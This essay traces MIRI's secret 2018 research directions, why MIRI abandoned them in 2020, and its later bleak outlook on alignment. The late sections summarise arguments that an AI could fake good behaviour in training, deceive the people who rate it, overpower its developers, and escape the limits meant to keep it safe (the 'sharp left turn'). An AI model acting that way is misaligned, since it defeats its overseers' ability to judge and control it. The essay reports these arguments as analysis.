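# How MIRI's 2018 research directions fared, and how its strategy changed afterwards

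## What MIRI set out to do in 2017 and 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose in the early years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It later gave up the idea of building such a system itself and began studying how anyone could build one safely. Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015 and at the time described the institute as one that studies "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

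In 2017 MIRI started the research now called "the 2018 directions", after the public outline Soares gave in November 2018. It kept nearly all of the technical content private. Two years after that outline, MIRI reported that the effort had "largely failed". Its leaders published a bleak view of the whole field in 2021 and 2022, and from 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication first.

MIRI is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In MIRI's view, much of the difficulty comes from gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's neural networks. A program measures the network's error on some task, adjusts each of the network's many internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and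 repeats this a vast number of times. The developers choose the task and the measure of error, but they do not write the procedure the network ends up using and often cannot say how it works.

MIRI's older line of research, Agent Foundations, is mathematical work on how an agent should reason and decide, especially an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It produced logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Agent Foundations continued as a separate programme alongside the 2018 directions, though Soares saw both as approaches to the same problem.

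### From a good future back to a choice of design

The new research came after MIRI's senior staff began to expect AGI somewhat sooner than before, a change MIRI announced in April 2017. Their reasons, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), included the money and talent flowing into AI and the success of AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top human Go players without, in MIRI's view, any large conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035.

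MIRI acknowledged that if AGI was nearer, it was also more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. That was a reason to work on neural networks, and in 2016 the institute had planned to start on an agenda for advanced machine learning systems. But it instead announced some "very preliminary and exploratory" safety research, which by late 2018 included a search for an alternative to gradient descent. The strategy it set out in December 2017 partly explains why.

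In a fundraising post that month, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good outcome. It asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, then asked the same question about each answer until it reached something people could do now.

MIRI's reasoning started from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. It thought people could say very little with confidence about what that future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period to work the question out, which could not begin until the danger of an AGI catastrophe within decades had ended. Ending that danger would take some powerful technology. MIRI had several candidates in mind, which it did not name, and it expected AGI to arrive before any of them. It therefore thought the most likely way to get one in time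 was to have an early AGI help develop it by automating a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

An AGI built for this purpose is what MIRI called a "minimal aligned AGI". "Minimal" refers to its capabilities: it can do what is necessary to end the danger and as little as possible beyond that, because every further capability makes alignment harder. (MIRI added a note to the post warning readers not to take the phrase as "minimally aligned", which would be nearly the opposite.)

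MIRI thought a project capable of building one would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, along with good security, trustworthy command and several other qualities. It believed no existing project had all of these. The developers would also need a "strong white-boxed system understanding". They would know which cognitive problems each part of the system was solving and how the parts interacted, and they could account for all the computation behind its thinking, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen hole. They would accept only changes that preserved this understanding.

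MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years. It thought that leading researchers would have to steer early on towards designs that are easy to understand and align, and that someone would have to find out what such designs look like. MIRI focused its own research on that question and hoped to share what it learned with the leading developers, with whom it said it was generally on good terms.

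MIRI claimed that this chain was the most probable route to a good outcome, which is compatible with thinking that a good outcome was unlikely. It also allowed that there were less probable routes and that other people should put resources into them. The links are judgements, and MIRI had not yet written up much of the thinking behind them. The judgement about alignment after the fact matters most for the research programme, because a reader who thought that developers could learn to align neural networks as they went along had no strong reason to look for a replacement.

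### The three themes

Nate Soares (2018) described the programme in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several MIRI staff helped write. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a predecessor of the work about three years earlier. Soares grouped the ideas under three themes.

The most ambitious direction was the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Optimization means finding whatever scores best on some measure, and gradient descent is the standard method. Soares wanted a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, and for some of the same reasons, but with "significantly better alignment characteristics". It did not have to match gradient descent in speed or convenience.

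The case against relying on gradient descent rests on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected human genes only for spreading into the next generation, but it produced brains that want other things that merely accompanied reproduction in the past, and people now use birth control. Soares feared that developers might likewise train a system hard on one target and get a system that internally pursues a different one. Making current systems more robust would not remove the problem, because an AGI built on the same principles would still be too opaque to align in practice.

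A second group of ideas concerned parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", so that a person examining the mechanism could see its reasoning. Soares ruled out the easy way of doing this, which was to return to the older style of AI in which programmers write the symbols and rules by hand. The work also had to keep some contact with the kind of processing that neural networks do below the level of explicit symbols. The third theme was experiments on specific alignment problems, which Soares did not name but described as deeper than any yet put into a computational environment.

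MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions, and infrastructure to repeat those tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks, before a program runs, that every function receives and returns the right kind of data. They often thought about the code through type theory, the mathematics behind such checks, in which a program can also serve as a proof. Soares presented this to prospective staff as an attraction, since the work would answer clear questions such as whether the code type-checks or whether there is a proof. MIRI withheld further details, and Soares came closest to stating a concrete research problem in one line of the post's recruiting section, about whether there is a "loophole-free" way to set an upper limit on how much optimization goes on inside an optimizer.

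The programme was meant to produce "deconfusion", which Soares defined as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, as is a ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract it from both sides of an equation. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that words like "optimization" and "aiming" were still as muddled as "infinity" was around 1700, and that nobody could aim a powerful AI system precisely while they stayed that way.

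This goal makes the work hard to judge. Soares called it "blue sky" research, said that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and conceded that for the moment people had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Among the evidence Soares offered was a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem from Agent Foundations, found as a by-product of work on the new directions. The problem concerns how an agent can trust a successor that reasons the way it does. Soares said that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

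### Why MIRI kept the results private

In April 2017, MIRI planned to keep the exploratory work private at least until late that year, and to review that decision in the autumn. By November 2018, the secrecy had become a general policy, "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Part of the worry was that good alignment research might help people build more powerful AI, which Soares explained with two examples from mathematics. A computer ordinarily calculates a square root as a single number, which is slightly off. In interval arithmetic, the program takes a pair of numbers between which the true value must lie and returns another such pair, so the user knows how large the error can be. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, but it doesn't make computation faster. If MIRI's results were like interval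 arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible.

Probability theory is the other example. It was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it cannot classify a picture of a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's results played a similar role, publishing them might speed up the technology MIRI feared, and nobody could predict which ideas a given insight would lead to five or ten years later.

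The danger in publishing MIRI's ideas depends on how long AGI takes. If deep learning was already close to AGI, the danger would be small, because other researchers would have no time to turn those ideas into more capable systems. But in that case MIRI's work could help mainly by contributing directly to deep learning, and its new foundations were meant to depart from deep learning. The programme could help most if AGI was far off, which was also when publishing would be most dangerous. Because MIRI's staff disagreed so much about timelines, Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if they were short.

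Another reason was that some researchers, including Soares, reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences for AI capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely on retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI called this an empirical observation, but it rests on the researchers' impressions of their own thinking, and Soares gave no comparison of what they produced in the two settings. Writing for outsiders also took time. Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from early drafts anyway, and compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned their contents into equations.

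These plans reflected Soares's view that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the core problems of alignment than to outreach. When MIRI's staff said they were doing alignment research, he wrote, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach", that is, persuading the field to take AGI safety more seriously. He thought outreach could be valuable but that it already made up most of the world's activity on the subject. Five years later, MIRI reversed course and prioritized outreach over research.

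Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. Outside researchers would not benefit from its insights, and MIRI would get less useful feedback from them. Donors would have less information for deciding whether to support the work, and keeping secrets would be a social and logistical burden. MIRI meant to offset the damage to recruiting, and Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers down. He expected that the other drawbacks would probably be felt in full.

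The loss of feedback looks the most serious of these, even without hindsight. A research group can learn that it is on the wrong track when a demonstration fails or a critic spots the error. Soares had already said that demonstrations gave only weak support, and the policy removed most of the critics.

### Early reactions

Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted a link to the announcement on the forum LessWrong, and the first responses are in the comments on that post, Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace thought the policy sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress, but "a very bad strategy" for building a field. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing how to prevent an attack because the discussion could give somebody the idea. He added that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses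 has a real drawback.

Other commenters discussed how the policy would affect people outside MIRI. One, who writes as TurnTrout and was planning a dissertation on closely related questions, understood the reasons for the policy but did not look forward to duplicating insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson said Soares had left out the bright young people who might join in five years and who learn the subject by reading what MIRI publishes. Hobson suggested putting rough notes online once somebody was confident they were safe.

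Soares had already addressed some of this in the post, conceding that the later MIRI releases a result, the more likely it is that someone else will have spent effort finding it independently. Soares also invited outsiders working on the same problems to get in touch or join MIRI. Potential recruits could attend workshops for computer scientists, or do a summer programme or an internship. None of this quite answers Hobson, whose trainees would want something to read well before they were ready to apply.

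Two comments addressed the technical plan, little of which was public. John Maxwell objected that MIRI used "optimization" in two senses, for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to make the world match its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that MIRI, whose research aimed at deconfusion, was confusing itself by conflating them. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. Steiner argued that any model that can recognise a cat will be very complicated, whatever its foundations. On this point, Soares offered only an assurance in his post that MIRI knew many attempts of this kind were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" and believed that its own avenues "have a shot".

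The discussion reached beyond the forum as well: MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) links to an exchange about research-sharing between the news site Axios and Jack Clark of OpenAI, which followed up on the post. Funders had to decide what to do about research they could not read. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended $50,000 for MIRI in the spring. The reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report are the quality of the staff, their record of working on alignment when nobody rewarded it, the support of other funders, and published work such as logical induction. The fund's evaluator took the staff's integrity as grounds for backing them even where their decisions made no sense from outside. This is a judgement about people, and it would have come out much the same whatever was happening inside the 2018 directions. (The grant was small because MIRI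 already had enough money.)

### What could be checked later

In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It expected that meeting this goal would raise its budget from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Donors then took MIRI's fundraiser past its third and last target, $1.25 million. MIRI had said that reaching this target would let it add staff about twice as quickly, so a lack of money would not easily explain a shortfall in hiring. MIRI (2018) repeated the goal a year later, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) summarizes the ambition as "grow big and grow fast".

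The hiring goal also indirectly tested a claim about the research. In its Agent Foundations work, MIRI had only known how to use a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that the new directions were mapped out well enough for excellent engineers from many backgrounds to have their work "efficiently converted into research progress". They needed no doctorate or machine learning experience, only the ability of a very good programmer at Google and a serious interest in the problem. Outsiders can count the engineers who joined, but only people inside MIRI could see whether their work turned into progress.

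MIRI's tone changed between 2017 and 2018. In 2017 it cautioned donors that "experiment" means that most things one tries do not work, and that they should not expect immediate success. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some at MIRI hoped it would eventually open a way into every basic problem of aligning an AGI for limited tasks. Soares put no date on "soon" and named no result that would count as a reason to stop. Soares mentioned in passing that many at MIRI had views about which short-term feats would indicate progress, but did not list the feats.

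## Why MIRI dropped the research in December 2020

In December 2019, a year after describing the 2018 directions in public, MIRI published a fundraising post that included Soares's assessment of the work (MIRI, 2019). Soares said that progress had been "slower than expected", but reported "a sense of steady progress" and feeling a little less confused each week.

Typically, the researchers would get stuck on something they wanted to do, stare at the difficulty for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. Or they would notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all required order theory, the mathematics of how things rank relative to one another. Separate parts of their framework would turn out to be the same, which made the whole simpler. Soares admitted that this description was "extremely abstract". The hope was that enough such progress would make possible exciting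 results on the core obstacles to alignment. Soares expected those results "reasonably soon", though he had previously expected them sooner.

The framework's growing simplicity is weak evidence that the research was working. Researchers on the right track would see this, but so would researchers building something elegant that never addresses the problem. Results would have distinguished the two cases, but there were none to report. Soares added that this kind of research often goes years between sizeable results, so one year without them did not mean much. By that standard, a second such year would not have meant much either, but it was enough for MIRI to change course.

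### The verdict

On 21 December 2020 MIRI published its next strategy update, by its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon. In a statement included in the update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there (MIRI, 2020).

The failure Soares announced was a loss of confidence by the two people who knew the work best. Soares did not report a failed experiment or a disproved conjecture. In 2018 he had not named any result that would count as a reason to stop, so the decision could not be checked against one. In its newsletter nine days later, MIRI put it more mildly, saying that it had made less concrete progress than it expected and was "scaling back" the work.

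Soares could not say why the project had failed, and listed three possible causes: "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. The cause affects whether the work is worth trying again. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, a better-run team could succeed with it. If the domain is very hard, the same work might pay off after many more years. If the theory is wrong, nobody should repeat the attempt. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought somebody might yet rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong in MIRI's approach. Their view leans away from blaming the theory, without ruling it out.

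MIRI did not drop the research for lack of money. During 2020 it had received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. It decided against a formal winter fundraiser because it wanted to firm up its plans before making its case to donors.

The pandemic is another possible explanation. MIRI had moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March, and it thought the move had helped. Many of its researchers were living and working together in small quarantine groups, and they felt that research and coordination had sped up, which shortened feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction. MIRI counted the turn away from the 2018 directions as the biggest of those changes. If MIRI was right, the new arrangements helped its researchers see sooner that the work was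 not paying off. Outsiders have only the researchers' own impressions as evidence, as with the retreats that Soares had cited in favour of secrecy.

Some of the staff who had worked on the programme left MIRI because it was moving away from the lines of work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group.

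MIRI had no replacement plan. It listed three possibilities, which were not mutually exclusive. It might house a more varied set of research approaches, commit to an entirely new approach if it found one with a real chance of working, or carry ideas from the 2018 directions forward in some other form. Its next research was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere, because its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen.

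### The deadline argument

The one substantive reason Soares gave was that the research was going too slowly. Alignment results have to be ready before somebody builds AGI, so if a line of work is slow enough, it is better to switch to a project with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems, even if the slow work is sound.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the current programme has a 60% chance of being sound but needs another 25 years, and there is a 10% chance that AGI will take longer than that. The programme then has a 6% chance of being both sound and in time. Suppose a rival project has only a 15% chance of being sound but needs eight years, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will take longer than that. The rival's overall chance is 10.5%, so it is the better bet even though it is only a quarter as likely to be sound.

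Whether the researchers should switch depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If the chance that AGI is more than 25 years away rises to 50%, and the chance that it is more than eight years away to 90%, the slow programme has a 30% chance of succeeding and its rival 13.5%. The researchers should then stay with the slow programme.

The argument also depends on having a rival project to move to. In December 2020 MIRI had none, and was giving up a known programme to search for one. With the first set of numbers, if the search has only a one-in-three chance of finding a project as good as the rival, moving is worth 3.5% and staying is worth 6%. The argument supports MIRI's decision only if its leaders had very little hope left for the old work or a fair amount for the search. That much hope for the search would be a little surprising, since they were pessimistic about nearly every proposal in the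 field. They did hedge by leaving some staff on the rescue effort.

The argument rests on two further assumptions. The first is that half-finished work is worthless, though another group might complete it. The second is that MIRI could not work faster. A year earlier, MIRI had said it was optimistic about turning extra staff hours into faster progress, and planned to keep hiring for that reason. If doubling the team had halved the time needed, the calculation could have favoured continuing the research. MIRI did not explain in its 2020 update what happened to this optimism.

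MIRI also did not publish the estimates needed for such a calculation, so readers cannot check whether its reasoning applied. Soares referred to a "sense of how far off AGI may be" but did not give a date, say whether that sense had changed, or estimate how much longer the programme would have needed. MIRI's latest figure was its staff's combined estimate from 2017.

### Forecasts and outcomes

MIRI had made several predictions that outsiders could later check. The one about engineers comes from its *2018 Update* (2018), and the others come from its fundraising posts.

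| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around ten new research staff in two years | December 2017 | Eight by December 2019, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
| Around ten more by the end of 2021 | December 2019 | MIRI changed strategy in December 2020, and some staff left |
| Spending of $3.5 million in 2019, later raised to $4.4–5.5 million | December 2017; late 2018 | About $6 million |
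| Spending of $6.4–7.4 million in 2020 | December 2019 | Slightly above $7.4 million |
| Engineers' work turns efficiently into research progress | November 2018 | "Limited progress" in 2020, by MIRI's own account |
| Exciting results "reasonably soon" | December 2019 | MIRI had announced none when its leaders gave up a year later |

MIRI came close to its first hiring target and spent more than it had forecast in both years. It attributed the 2020 excess largely to relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. Its failed predictions were about what the people and money would produce, so it is hard to blame the outcome on a lack of either, at least for MIRI as a whole.

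These figures cover the entire institute, so they are a poor guide to what the 2018 directions cost. Evan Hubinger, one of the 2019 hires, planned to work on a problem in conventional machine learning: how to make sure that a trained network pursues the goal its training rewarded. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had joined in 2018, was mainly trying to build fast programming languages that also allow mathematical proofs about programs, though he helped with MIRI's engineering projects too. MIRI has not said how many of its roughly 20 researchers worked on the programme or what share of the budget it took.

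The paper on tiling agents that Soares had promised in 2018 does not appear among the write-ups MIRI highlighted in 2019 or in 2020.

### What MIRI did not give up

Soares's verdict was about the search for an alternative to gradient descent, and MIRI continued Agent Foundations, its mathematical work on agents. Some readers took the December 2020 post to mean that Agent Foundations had failed. One donors' guide to AI safety charities, updated four days after the post, described the abandoned research as deconfusion work on "agent foundation" questions. The mistake is easy to make because MIRI used "deconfusion" for both programmes and had said little about one of them.

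MIRI named two pieces of mathematical work as its most interesting public research of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agency in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. MIRI warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", so an outsider can't judge the private research by the quality of these two pieces.

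### What outsiders could know

The same donors' guide compared each organisation's output with its budget, which is a reasonable method only if the organisation makes its output public. At the end of 2019, its author gave little weight to Soares's admission of slow progress, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation likes to sound. The author accepted that some research might have to be secret, but noted that a group may also keep quiet because it has nothing worth publishing, or because it enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets. A year later, the author still found MIRI very difficult to evaluate and could discuss only a few public posts by its staff.

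Readers of the 2019 edition raised two good objections. The first was that an organisation that tells its donors in the middle of a fundraiser that it is disappointed is probably not just promoting itself. In hindsight they were right, and Soares's report deserved more weight than the guide gave it. They also doubted that secrecy had lost MIRI much scrutiny, because hardly anyone outside had checked its work when it was public. The few who did had mostly said that they didn't see why it would succeed, which doesn't help a researcher find the error. This is a fair reply to the worry that nondisclosure removed MIRI's critics, but it shows only that MIRI lost little scrutiny, not that it could do without what it lost.

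Large funders did not publish much more. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI in 2020. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and said that, with money still due from an earlier grant, it would cover roughly 60% of the predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy explained briefly that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount through "aggregated judgments". The explanation does not discuss the private research. The money was for general support, so the committee may have been backing the staff, the Agent Foundations work or the 2018 directions, and the explanation does not show in what proportions.

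Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many colleagues were working on secret projects that Taylor learned almost nothing about. According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If this is accurate, the rule protected very little, because knowing that a colleague has a secret project reveals almost nothing about what is in it. The rule also made it harder for researchers to find each other's mistakes.

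Soares, by contrast, recalled that the researchers themselves wanted to do closed research, and that they then argued at length about what each project could keep private, including who was working on it. He said he told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to work. In comments on a later post by Taylor, Soares described many of Taylor's claims as "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Taylor still reported hearing the rule from leadership at a meeting and contesting it, but acknowledged that not everyone remembered it. Duncan Sabien, who then had a non-technical job at MIRI and had not overlapped with Taylor, objected that Taylor presented interpretations as facts. Both sides agree that researchers kept projects secret from one another, but they dispute who wanted the secrecy.

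Taylor also doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but conceded that disillusionment might have influenced this view. The opinion is weak evidence about the 2018 directions, because Taylor left in the programme's first year and, by the same account, knew almost nothing about the secret projects. Taylor's testimony about secrecy inside the office is more useful, because Taylor experienced that secrecy directly and it bears on the first of Soares's three causes, a failure of execution. However, nobody has shown that the secrecy contributed to the failure.

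In late 2025, Sabien gave a more favourable judgement. Commenting on MIRI's fundraiser, he called a research push that had not worked out "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project involving many people and built on a speculative idea, which fits the 2018 directions well. But he dated it to 2020 and 2021, whereas MIRI started the programme in 2017 and turned away from it at the end of 2020. He may have been thinking of the last part of the programme, which he was there for. MIRI has said that it continued to support the research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. He may instead have meant one of the new experiments that staff took up after the change of course. The first reading is more likely, but not certain. Sabien was giving a personal opinion, and said that he could not speak for Soares or Yudkowsky.

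MIRI has since published no technical content from the programme, including the algorithms its researchers tried, any code, or an account of where they got stuck. The original reason for secrecy may still apply if people at MIRI keep some hope in the theory. But without these details, a group with a similar idea today cannot find out whether MIRI has already tried it, or which of Soares's three causes it would face.

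## How MIRI came to expect that alignment would not be solved in time, 2021–2022

After giving up on the 2018 directions as its main effort, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan, a period it described in its next strategy update (MIRI 2024). During that time, it also supported Agent Foundations and the 2018 directions on a smaller scale, talked with other people working on the danger of AI, and wrote up many of its background views.

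MIRI did not fully carry out any of the three options it had listed in December 2020. It never committed to a new approach, because its leaders did not find one they believed in. It carried forward the ideas from the 2018 directions only in a limited way, by continuing to support those directions at a reduced level. It came closest to the remaining option, which was to house a more varied set of approaches. Rob Bensinger wrote in 2022 that MIRI's researchers chose their own directions without needing approval from Yudkowsky or Soares, and that the institute was not concentrating on any one line of work.

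But MIRI did not try to expand its Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size. According to Bensinger, it mainly wanted people who could produce promising new ideas about alignment, and executives who could run large projects with little supervision. It often sent other applicants to Redwood Research, an alignment group that Bensinger said wanted engineers much more than MIRI did. Four years earlier, MIRI had been recruiting engineers for its own programme.

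### Why MIRI began to publish its views

Bensinger gave two reasons for the new openness. MIRI had become less sure which concrete steps would help most, and it had come to think that a good outcome was more likely if the wider community had "much more candid and honest conversations" and produced more people who thought clearly about the problem. Soares and Yudkowsky also had more time to write, since they were no longer spending their time on alignment research. In 2022, for example, MIRI released a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky almost unedited, after years of failing to produce a revision it liked.

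MIRI was publishing its opinions about the situation and about other people's proposals, which was compatible with its nondisclosure policy. If MIRI had had a plan it trusted, it could have treated explaining itself as a distraction. Without one, its best hope may have been that somebody else would find a plan, and that person would need to know what MIRI thought the obstacles were.

The openness came more from individuals on internet forums than from the institute. Bensinger admitted in April 2022 that a post on MIRI's strategy was overdue, but it did not appear until January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* was its first since July 2022.

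The first large release was the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of discussions with other researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. In one discussion, published that November, somebody asked Yudkowsky what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could decide for them. His first answer was "I don't know". He considered the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone", as MIRI later quoted him. He thought the only option left was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a welcome surprise that would prove part of his understanding wrong. He had a few ideas for machine learning experiments, but wanted to try them only in a closed project whose results nobody would publish.

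### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable". Lawfare, a site about law and national security, called the announcement "ostensibly" an April Fools' Day joke. Some readers could not tell how much of it he meant.

In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, Bensinger replied that the only jokes were the title and the last answer, in which Yudkowsky half-pretended that the rest was a joke. He said the pessimism was sincere, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the danger and did not require its researchers to agree with Yudkowsky. Bensinger had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who answered put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He acknowledged that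 five people may not represent the whole team.

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%. He proposed this measure because people find it hard to keep working towards a goal they do not expect to reach. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, accepted for the sake of argument both the bleak forecast and the aim of maximizing the log odds, but called the framing "demotivating and depressing".

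Yudkowsky also attacked a common defence of unlikely plans: if some hopeful assumption is false, everyone will die anyway, so researchers may as well work as if it is true. He objected that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, it has less than a 1% chance of working. Bensinger thought that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was relying on unrealistic assumptions, such as that a system's good behaviour will carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do.

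### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

The fullest statement of the case is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of 43 numbered points. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that carried out some hugely important engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and wrote that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. But he claimed that people were not on course to work out what is in that textbook before they needed it.

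Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having only one try. Scientists usually solve hard problems by making mistakes and correcting them. But if developers fail to align an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody survives to correct the mistake. Developers can learn from weaker systems first, but he expected many of the problems to appear only in stronger ones. For example, an AI must be capable enough to understand what its developers want to see before it can deliberately fake good behaviour, and more generally it must be capable enough to overpower them before that becomes a real option. Developers might provoke these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one and find solutions that still worked on a much more capable system.

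They would also have to succeed quickly, because chips are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. A careful developer who built only a weak, safe system would not stop the rest. Somebody would need an AGI powerful enough to stop them, and such an AGI would itself be dangerous. MIRI's 2017 plan had relied on a similar system, the "minimal aligned AGI", but Yudkowsky no longer saw a way to get one. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, found it plausible that humanity must succeed both quickly and on the first try, but was "in no way confident in it".

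Yudkowsky expected today's training methods to fail this test. Developers cannot let an AI kill people in order to mark the behaviour as wrong, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns also holds in dangerous ones. He argued that its abilities would carry over much better than its good aims:

- When a system is wrong about how the world works, its predictions fail and training corrects it. There is more or less one right answer, and every test pushes the system towards it.
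- Many different aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. If a system's aims match the developers' aims on the tests and differ from them elsewhere, nothing in the training corrects it.
- Human approval is an unreliable measure of good aims, because a system can also earn approval by deceiving the people who give it.

Yudkowsky's evidence was the analogy with evolution that Soares had used in 2018. He stressed that evolution is the only process of this kind known to have produced general intelligence. But a single case is weak evidence for a general law, and the analogy is imperfect because evolution had no developers who could examine the results and change the training.

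Yudkowsky's verdict on the field is harder to check because it rests largely on his own ability to tell good work from bad. He argued that most alignment researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, so an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He also said he could immediately see gaping holes in every existing plan. He granted that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

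Soares made a related case in mid-2022, in posts arguing that other researchers' plans miss the hard part of the problem. He was especially concerned about what he called the "sharp left turn". Thomas Kwa, who later worked under Soares, explained the idea in a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023). Under some conditions a system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment does, and Soares thought practical AGI designs would very probably meet those conditions. A system might then become generally capable, become dangerous and escape the limits that had kept it safe, all at about the same time, so a plan that relied on those limits would fail when people needed it.

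In a passage quoted in the comments on MIRI's 2024 update, Soares described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, though perhaps a somewhat trickier one. He called it "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. His pessimism therefore must have come largely from how people were approaching the problem and how little time they had.

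### A later project under Soares

From September 2022 Kwa worked at MIRI on a small team that Vivek Hebbar had assembled and Soares occasionally mentored. The team first tried to characterise the sharp left turn, and later to understand idealised forms of reasoning towards a goal. Although this work was not part of the 2018 directions, it was also an attempt at deconfusion and met some similar difficulties.

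Kwa reported that the team usually examined a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and abandoned it after a few days or months. The team had too few concrete problems, which led to a "severe lack of feedback loops". Soares met the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six, which Kwa thought was worse than a short weekly meeting. Kwa attributed the difficulties to the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and trouble communicating with him.

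The team also kept much of its work private. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas even from the team's members, because they were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. The members worried that his way of thinking might spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Kwa later made a very rough estimate of that risk. He gave the way of thinking a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50% chance if its members talked to many people. By this estimate, the risk was about 2% with care and 7.5% without, so secrecy reduced it by about five percentage points.

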